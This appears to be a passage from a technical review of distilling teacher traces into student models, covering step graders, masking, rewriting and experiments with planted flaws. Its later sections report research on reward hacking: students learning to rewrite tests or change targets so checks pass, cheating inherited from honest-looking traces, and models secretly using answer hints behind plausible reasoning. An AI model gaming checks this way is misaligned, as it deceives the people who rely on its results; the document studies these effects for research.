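The repairs may not explain much of this. On four benchmarks, fine-tuning alone gave an average of 28.84% with the repaired traces and 28.77% without them. Gong and colleagues call this drop significant, but at 0.07 points it plainly isn't. Adding the repaired traces brought small gains on three of the benchmarks, offset by one fewer right answer on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The set with repairs was also more than twice as large, so even these gains may not come from the repairs. The trajectory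 reward looks far more useful, since the average was 34.95% with it and 28.97% without. However, five of those six points come from AIME 2024, where the difference is six problems.

### Rewriting what the student couldn't have known

Some of a teacher's steps are right but unsuitable for the student because they depend on information the student won't have. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared masking such steps with rewriting them. The teacher, a 27-billion-parameter model that plans a simulated robot's actions, could consult stored notes on each task, but the 9-billion-parameter student could not.

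They removed the notes from each trace and flagged any turn that mentioned the notes, repeated eight consecutive words from them, or contained a number found only in them. In one training set, they masked the flagged turns. In the other, a model rewrote the reasoning in those turns so that it no longer referred to the notes, a judge checked the result, and only approved turns became training targets. The tool calls kept their original arguments.

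| Treatment of dependent turns | Turns trained on | Updates | Success on LIBERO-PRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 18.1% |
| Masked | 27,110 | 424 | 55.2% |
| Rewritten, partway through | 40,047 | 438 | 60.2% |
| Rewritten, full pass | 40,047 | 626 | 64.6% |

One pass through the larger set updates the model more times, which could by itself explain a better score. At about the same number of updates, the gap between the two students shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.0, which is roughly twice the standard error with 800 test episodes. Liu and colleagues point out that this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the students also trained on different numbers and kinds of turns.

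Another reason not to expect the same gain elsewhere is that the student can only memorize some of the call details. Those details came from the hidden notes, and the rewritten turns give a new reason for the call, much like reasoning that a model adds to a trace after the fact. Memorizing works here because the training and test episodes use the same underlying tasks from different starting positions. In a shop, this would be like training a model to call look_up_order(118) when nobody had mentioned the order number.

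### Training a model to grade steps

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge steps, instead of asking a general-purpose model to do it. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues did this for mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly saw solutions that the current grader rated highly despite a wrong answer, because these were certain to contain a mistake it had missed.

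The grader is a language model fine-tuned to predict the label after the last token of each step. The labels stop at the first wrong step. The score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is right, which Lightman and colleagues calculate by multiplying the step probabilities:

$$\text{score}(\tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} p_\phi(\text{step } i \text{ is right} \mid s_i, a_i)$$

A grader based on GPT-4 that scored individual steps chose one of many solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and 78.2% of its choices were correct. It clearly beat both a majority vote and a grader trained only on whether answers were right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the step grader got 72.9% right, the answer grader 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

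The two graders had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues added a controlled test on smaller models, using the large grader instead of human labellers. When the solutions were identical, training on step labels beat training on answer labels at every dataset size. Answer labels from the large grader also worked better than labels from checking only the final answer. They attribute this to false positives. The check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps, so a grader trained on it learns to accept those steps.

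These results are about choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so the paper doesn't show that step labels make a student model reason better.

Human labels at this scale are expensive, and a common substitute is to see how often a step leads to a right answer. A model continues from step $i$ several times, and the share of successes becomes the step's value:

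$$\hat v_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{continuation } j \text{ from } (s_i, a_i) \text{ reaches } y^*\big]$$

This gives sensible labels for trace C. Most continuations from the right lookup will end in "yes", so that step gets a high value, and most continuations from the wrong total will end in "no", so that step gets a low value. The method fails for trace B because nearly every continuation after the lookup of order 181 adds the prices to £640 and ends in "yes", which gives the wrong lookup a value close to 1. Like the final-answer filter, labels made this way miss wrong steps that still lead to the right answer.

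### Keeping traces whose steps and answer agree

Adding step scores directly to the reward invites a model to chase them. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use the scores only to choose which attempts to train on. Their method, PROF, works inside GRPO. The model makes more attempts at each problem than training needs. A program checks the answers, and a ready-made step grader scores the steps. With $r = 1$ for a right answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, and step scores $u_1, \dots, u_K$, the agreement between the two is

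$$c = r\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} u_i - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}(K = 1 \text{ or } K \ge K_{\max})\Big]$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalizes attempts written as a single step or as very many. PROF then ranks correct and incorrect attempts separately and keeps the numbers of each as equal as possible. For example, when choosing 8 attempts from 12 correct and 4 incorrect ones, it keeps the 4 correct attempts whose steps score best and all 4 incorrect ones. If there are too many incorrect attempts, the PROF-POS version picks among them at random, while PROF-BOTH keeps those whose steps score worst.

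Slinko and colleagues use masking because they value the good steps in failed traces, whereas PROF-BOTH is designed to leave such traces out. Both approaches make sense, because GRPO makes every step of a wrong attempt less likely, so using it to train on trace C would discourage the correct lookup.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended" means adding the step scores to the reward.

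| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Blended | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Selecting attempts by step score was consistently better than using the score as a reward, even with a weaker grader. Step scores were less useful for removing false positives, which are right answers reached through flawed reasoning. In 2,000 samples from the 7-billion-parameter model, Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the right answers. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that dropping half at random would remove. About 18% of the answers kept would still have flawed reasoning.

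Claude found flaws in 6% of the right answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained with ordinary GRPO. Ye and colleagues also sampled eight continuations from each step and found that the PROF-trained model's steps led to right answers more often. This is evidence of steadier progress toward the answer, but a step like the lookup in trace B would also score well on this measure.

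### Graders that make mistakes and reasoning that fools them

The main objection to all of these methods is that step graders make mistakes and a model can learn to score well with reasoning that only looks sound. With the blended reward, Ye and colleagues' models wrote longer and more repetitive solutions, which raised the average step score while accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports the opposite behavior, in which models packed an entire solution into one step because a single approved step gives a perfect average. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained on step scores alone reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and about 43% of the gain in score came from style.

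Training on fixed data gives a model fewer chances to exploit a grader, because the model isn't generating new attempts for the grader to score, but the grader's ordinary mistakes still affect what the model learns. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes on 1,000 tool-use traces, in which experts had labelled 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 models agreed with the experts on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of traces, it correctly identified the first wrong step or correctly found that there was none. The two strongest models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail both tended to label steps as correct, which makes them more likely to accept wrong steps.

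The experts' labels also show how many steps were wrong in successful tool-use traces, which the mathematics audits could not. Between 3.8% (BFCL) and 14.0% (HotPotQA) of steps were wrong, or very roughly 0.4 to 1 per successful trace. This isn't the share of traces that are false positives, because some traces contain several wrong steps and some of the mistakes were later corrected. In failed traces, between 32% and 65% of steps were wrong, partly because Fan and colleagues also count every step that depends on a mistake as wrong. Slinko and colleagues found that at most 24% of steps were wrong in a sample of failed programming traces. Masking wrong steps therefore probably saves less of a failed trace in short search tasks than in long programming ones.

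One way to answer the objection is to train better graders. Fan and colleagues trained a grader on 800 of their traces, rewarding it for agreeing with the experts, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Another approach is to use step grades only alongside a check on the result, as PROF does. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight traces for questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode judged only whether each trace had succeeded, its choices were right 56.6% of the time. Using step grades to choose among the traces it judged successful raised this to 64.2%. The percentages imply 53 questions, so the gain is four, but all five models they tried improved.

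Executed checks can also compensate for a judge's weaknesses. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted one of six kinds of fault into correct traces. Eight rules caught every fault of four kinds, including refunds without an eligibility check, but missed every case where the model used a valid but wrong tool. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check each step caught all of those cases and wrongly flagged none of 100 clean traces. The rules and this judge together would still miss most of the invented promises in replies to customers. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged all 100 clean traces. Adding a step judge can therefore easily make a dataset worse if nobody tests the judge on good traces first.

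### The cost of grading every step

Checking a final answer takes one comparison, whatever the length of the trace. The cost of grading steps depends on how the grader reads them. If a trace has $K$ steps of $L$ tokens each, a judge that labels them all in one call reads about $KL$ tokens. A judge called separately for each step, with the full history each time, reads

$$L(1 + 2 + \dots + K) = \frac{L\,K(K+1)}{2}$$

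If a judge grades each step separately and rereads all the earlier steps each time, a trace with 30 steps of 1,000 tokens requires it to read 465,000 tokens instead of 30,000. The judge in *Iris* avoids most of this by reading only a few neighbouring turns, but it could miss a conflict with a much earlier tool result. Lightman and colleagues' trained grader scores all the steps in a single pass.

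Estimating step values from continuations takes far more compute. With eight continuations from every step of a 20-step trace, a model has to write about 1,520 further steps. The environment also has to return to its earlier state before each continuation, which is impossible if a step has sent an email or refunded a real customer. It is easier to justify doing this once to train a grader than doing it to check every trace.

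PROF needs extra attempts as well as a grader. Ye and colleagues counted training on an attempt as three times the compute of one pass through the model, and found that PROF still beat ordinary GRPO by almost 2 points with the same total compute.

Slinko and colleagues paid $660 for a critic to label 5,000 traces in one call each, or about 13 cents a trace, which seems cheap compared with running a strong teacher on a programming task. If these traces were as long as the ones they labelled by hand, and the critic was as accurate on them, it correctly identified about one harmful step per trace and missed two or three.

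## Experiments in which the flaw is planted in advance

Judges miss many wrong steps, so nobody knows exactly which traces in ordinary training data are flawed. Researchers can instead plant a flaw, or choose traces with a known one, and then look for its effects in the student. Some measure whether the student gives fewer right answers. Others measure its conduct, meaning whether it starts to cheat. The effects on accuracy are often mild, and the effects on conduct can be much larger. In all the experiments below, the students write mathematics, maze solutions or short programs in one go, rather than calling a tool and reading the reply as the model does in the traces for order 118.

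### Traces that end in wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write 64 solutions to each training problem. They built one training set from the solutions with right answers and another from those with wrong answers, then trained smaller models on each. For most of the datasets, existing solutions written by people made a third training set. MBPP, in the table, consists of short Python tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

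| Task and student | Human solutions | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH, Gemma 9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MBPP, Gemma 2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP, Llama 8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP, Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Countdown, Gemma 2B | none | 36% | 16% |
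| Countdown, Llama 8B | none | 38% | 21% |
| Countdown, Qwen 1.5B | none | 34% | 18% |

In all seven rows with human solutions, the student did better after training on traces that all end in wrong answers than after training on the human solutions. But the human solutions were a weak baseline. The smaller Gemma student scored 17% on MATH after training on them, the same score it gets with no training when the prompt contains four worked examples.

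The last two columns matter more to a developer deciding whether to filter, because the same teacher wrote both sets. Right-answer traces did better in eight of the ten rows. Wrong-answer traces did better by one or two points in the other two, both on GSM8K, but there the sets probably also differ in difficulty. The teacher answered only 594 of the 7,473 problems wrongly, presumably the harder ones, while the right-answer set is a random sample of the same size.

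On Countdown, models trained on right-answer traces scored 16 to 20 points higher than those trained on wrong-answer traces. Chandra and colleagues point out that the task needs an exact sequence of operations. Wrong-answer traces also present an expression that misses the target as a success, which would be harmful to copy because the task is almost entirely to find an expression that reaches the target.

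The same paper also reports a test on MATH with the smaller Gemma student, in which thoroughly bad solutions replaced a growing share of the right-answer traces. The teacher wrote these solutions, which contained invented formulas and false lemmas.

| Share of flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH | Against human solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23% | +6 points |
| 25% | 18% | +1 |
| 50% | 14% | −3 |
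| 75% | 12% | −5 |
| 100% | 8% | −9 |

Chandra and colleagues take the second row as a sign of tolerance, since the student still does about as well as when trained on human solutions. But it gets more than a fifth fewer answers right than in the first row, which is not a small loss.

With 500 test problems, each score has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Chandra and colleagues report the best accuracy each run reached, which inflates all the scores.

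Style could explain why flawed traces beat correct human ones. Before training, the student's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on the generated sets, flawed or not, so the generated text was closer to what the student would write anyway. To test this explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for the smaller Gemma student and from 30% to 37% for the larger one, the larger student's best result with any training set. Style therefore probably explains much of why the human solutions did poorly. But it can't explain why correctness mattered a good deal in the dose test, where one teacher wrote all the traces and the starting losses were nearly equal.

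A final-answer filter would remove every planted trace in these experiments, so the experiments are more relevant to the value of failed traces than to false positives. Failed traces also helped the students in *Terminal-World*. Chandra and colleagues' only evidence on false positives is a small hand inspection of ten right-answer traces from each of two teachers. They found four fundamentally flawed traces from one teacher and two from the other. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

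One of the flawed traces calculates how many four-course programmes can be chosen from six courses if a programme must include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. It counts the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times each and leaves out the six with only one, but still reaches the correct total of nine.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 4,618 long mathematical traces from another model and damaged them in different ways. They trained a larger student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each version and compared the resulting models' average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

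| Training traces | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomized | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0% |
| All digits randomized | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| Extra steps inserted, at the 67% level | 52.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its individual steps hardly does. Most of the gap for wrong answers comes from three AIME 2024 problems, so it is even smaller than it looks.

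The digits are the more surprising case, since the student trained on statements like "1+1=3". Randomness probably explains much of it. Suppose a share $c$ of the digits is replaced, each by a digit drawn at random from 0 to 9. Then, at any position,

$$P(\text{right digit}) = 1 - c + \frac{c}{10}, \qquad P(\text{a given wrong digit}) = \frac{c}{10}$$

With $c = 0.7$, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7%, so a student that learns these frequencies exactly will still rank the right digit first. With $c = 1$, all ten digits are equally likely and the student has nothing to learn from them, which is consistent with the drop to 2.7%.

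The result for random digits does not show that a teacher's consistent errors are harmless, because those can make one particular wrong digit the most likely one. This student also already solved 84.8% of the problems in MATH500 before training. It was mostly learning to reason at length and check its work, and did not need to learn arithmetic from the traces. A student learning an unfamiliar tool has less prior knowledge to rely on.

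The damage from deleting steps matters in practice because developers may be tempted to tidy a trace by deleting its failed calls. Masking those calls, as Slinko and colleagues did, leaves the sequence intact.

In 2024, Havrilla and Iyer drew a related distinction between local mistakes, such as a single miscalculation, and errors that corrupt every later step. According to Chandra and colleagues' summary of that work, models tolerate many local mistakes in their training data but are highly sensitive to even a few of the errors that corrupt later steps. The wrong lookup in trace B is the second kind of error, because everything after it concerns the wrong order.

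### Reasoning that belongs to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models on reasoning that had nothing to do with the problem. The models, which had half a billion parameters, learned from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a search for the path, and the path itself.

The log came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always takes the cell $n$ with the lowest

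$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. Every line of the log has an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a log written by the student describes a valid search. Nobody can do that reliably for reasoning in ordinary language.

Valmeekam and colleagues made the corrupted training set by swapping the logs between mazes. Students trained on the swapped logs found about as many paths as students trained on the correct ones, and did better on types of maze absent from the training data. Even students trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log and then a correct path. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate without consistently making the logs more valid. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that the student may need only a consistent pattern to fit, whatever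 the steps mean.

That conclusion won't apply to most tool use. A maze contains everything needed to find the path, so the student can learn to produce the path directly from the maze and use the log only as padding or as room for extra computation. The question about order 118 doesn't contain the prices. If someone swapped the lookups between the shop's traces, the prices would no longer predict the answers and the student could only learn to guess. The maze result is more relevant when a teacher calls tools for questions it could answer without them.

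### A planted mistake to recover from

A planted flaw may help if the student doesn't learn to produce it. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, began some of a model's solutions with one wrong step and had the model finish them. A typical wrong step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees, which is the correct formula with the fraction upside down. In reinforcement learning, the model got a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so it was rewarded for correcting the mistake but not for making it.

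The student, Qwen3-4B, then solved 24% of problems that began with a misleading step, compared with 19% for a model trained without such openings. Both solved 41% of ordinary problems. The test had only 100 problems, so the five-problem advantage could easily be chance. Still, there was no sign that the flawed openings did harm, which makes sense because the student never had to imitate them. *FaithEyes* applies the same principle by masking a deliberately wrong first call.

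### Cheating that passes the tests

A student model can also learn to cheat from flawed traces. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown game into a programming task with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test. A model can solve the task honestly by filling in the blank, or cheat by changing the target to something easier or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the result with the original problem to show whether the model cheated.

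OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 traces and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues filtered the traces in the usual way, keeping the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) contained cheating. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several student models on all the traces they kept, then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using the same test as the main source of reward.

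Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had stayed honest. Immediately afterwards, these models still almost never cheated, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. But during reinforcement learning, several began cheating within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B ended up cheating in over 96% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest throughout, and two smaller models remained below 20%.

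The few cheats in the fine-tuning data seem to have made the students cheat, rather than the familiarity with editing both files that they gained from fine-tuning. In a test that varied the share of cheats but kept every set at 2,000 traces, three small students started to cheat sooner when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Two of them also had a lower final cheating rate at 5%, while the third, Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 80% at every share.

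Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheats matters, not the size of the dataset. Their fixed-size test can't separate the share of cheats from their number, since 5% of 2,000 traces is 100 cheats and 10% is 200. In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B trained on about 190 cheats among 15,599 traces and stayed below 20%, while in the fixed-size test 100 cheats among 2,000 traces took it to 80%. Diluting the cheats therefore seems to have helped this model, although the two runs also differ in the total amount of fine-tuning.

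The students may also have learned a particular way to cheat. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as the teacher had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had discovered cheating by itself always changed the target instead. The models differ in size as well as training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The students rewrote the test more and more often because reinforcement learning kept rewarding them for it. They would have gained no reward this way if they had been unable to edit the test, so Xiaomi's search for loopholes before training *MiMo-V2.6* is a sensible precaution. A better filter would also have caught these traces, since their final expressions were wrong.

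### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

No check of the answers could have caught the problem in the next experiment. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini short programming tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong. In one task, a function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A model can pass such a test only by writing a special case for it.

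To generate the traces, the researchers prompted the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest solutions, 146 in total. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these without the instruction to special-case. On new tasks of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated more than it had before the training. When they left the instruction in the training prompt, the same kind of training made cheating less common.

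Cheats that slipped through the screening are an unlikely explanation for the effect. A judge model screened the samples first, and Azarbal then read many of them and removed two or three more cheats. The effect had also appeared in an earlier version of the experiment that needed no judge, because the model chose between two ready-made programs.

Another possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Azarbal and colleagues expected this to happen only if teacher and student share a base model, so they trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did when trained with the instruction left in. A shared base model therefore can't fully explain the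 effect, though it may add to it in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

The cheating is most likely passed on through the written reasoning, because the filter removed the traces that cheat but kept thoughts that often lead to cheating. Half of the honest traces mention the tests, and 32% state an intention to pass them. In one, the model plans to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then writes a correct function.

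A simple calculation shows how this could raise the rate of cheating in one model and lower it in another. Suppose a model cheats only after reasoning about how to pass the tests. Then

$$P(\text{cheat}) = P(\text{test-minded reasoning}) \times P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{test-minded reasoning})$$

If a model reasons this way 10% of the time and cheats in half of those cases, it cheats this way 5% of the time overall. Training on the honest traces might make it reason this way 50% of the time but cheat in only 30% of those cases, because the traces never end in cheating. The overall rate would then rise to 15%. For a model that starts at 90% and 80%, the overall rate is 72%, and it falls to 25% if training brings both figures to 50%. These numbers are invented, but a reader who commented on the post proposed much the same mechanism.

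Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would test this directly, and Azarbal agreed in the post's comments that the experiment would be valuable. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from 146 examples and one kind of task. Azarbal and colleagues think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

The set-up resembles common practice, because many recipes give the teacher instructions or hints that the student never sees. If the shop's teacher were told that a program will check only for "yes" or "no", it might look up the right order, add the prices correctly and still remark that only the last word counts. The trace would pass a final-answer filter, and probably a step filter, since every step is sound.

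Removing cheats during reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that excluding every successful exploit from training did not always stop a model from learning to cheat.

### Right answers from a model that has begun to cheat

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied cheating that can't be detected from the answer alone. They hid the right answer to each mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as an identification number, and gave programming tasks a similar hint. A model can use the hint and still write plausible reasoning. To check for this, they replaced the hint with a wrong one and counted the original success as cheating if the model's answer was no longer right.

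The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on such prompts and stopped when it had only partly learned to use the hints. They then had this model answer the training problems and kept the responses with right answers. To choose a subset of these for fine-tuning, they used random selection, an existing detector called TRACE, or their own method. TRACE cuts the reasoning short at several points and tests how early the model can give the right answer.

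Their method sorts responses by what they would teach. For each prompt $x$ and response $y$, it computes the gradient of the training loss for a small set of added parameters $\phi$, compresses it with a fixed random matrix $M$ and scales it to length 1:

$$F(x, y) = \frac{M\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(y \mid x; \phi)}{\lVert M\,\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(y \mid x; \phi) \rVert}$$

A response's gradient shows how fine-tuning on that response would change the parameters. Clustering divides the resulting fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model reads 16 responses from each to decide which group contains the cheating responses. Each new response then gets a score based on its distance from the centres of the two groups.

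In the table, "genuine" means that an answer stays right whichever hint the prompt contains. "With hint" is the share of right answers when the hint is correct.

| Selection for fine-tuning | Code, genuine | Code, with hint | Mathematics, genuine | Mathematics, with hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 19.6% | 49.5% | 30.5% | 42.0% |
| Random | 15.9% | 54.6% | 32.0% | 45.8% |
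| TRACE | 15.4% | 67.2% | 35.0% | 47.1% |
| Gradient fingerprints | 23.3% | 32.8% | 37.1% | 45.7% |

Random selection, which is the ordinary final-answer filter, left the model worse than before on the programming tasks but helped slightly on mathematics. The reason may be that only about 40% of the starting model's right answers in programming were genuine (19.6 out of 49.5), compared with 73% in mathematics, so most of the right answers in programming taught the student to use the hint. On a third dataset, of multiple-choice logic questions with no hints, the score rose from 45.6% to 48.3% with random selection, but that is a difference of about six questions.

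Fine-tuning a model on its own output can lower its accuracy for other reasons, as it did for Gemma in Goldie and colleagues' experiment. That can't fully explain the drop here, because the same procedure with better-chosen responses raised the score to 23.3%. But the better selection may also have contained different problems, so the gain may not come entirely from removing cheats. The repair was also far from complete, since a model trained without hints from the start reached 36.5% on the programming tasks and 48.4% on mathematics.

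### Larger students and longer traces

The largest student model of known size in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and it was tested only for accuracy. The open models tested for conduct have at most 8 billion. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are presumably much larger, but the evidence on them comes from 146 short programs.

The results show no steady trend with model size. In *Shape of Thought*, training on right-answer traces rather than wrong-answer ones gave an advantage on MATH of four points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and two for the 9-billion one, a difference too small to mean much. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that cheated most after fine-tuning on the full set had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but so did the models that most resisted cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, in which a fixed number of harmful examples was enough to corrupt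 a model regardless of the dataset's size. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their own models needed a higher share of such examples because the models were much smaller. If so, developers of large models couldn't rely on adding more data to dilute the harmful examples.

In long tool traces, unlike in any of this material, the teacher can often correct a mistake after reading a tool's reply. But an environment with many files and services also has more loopholes than a single test file.

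To test trace B itself, someone would have to plant wrong order numbers in a known share of correct traces, rerun the lookups and keep only the traces whose "yes" or "no" stays right. The students would then face questions where looking up the wrong order gives the wrong answer. Two kinds of error would be worth testing, a random order number each time and a swap of the same two digits every time. If the explanation for the randomized digits is right, students should mostly be unaffected by the first kind and copy the second.
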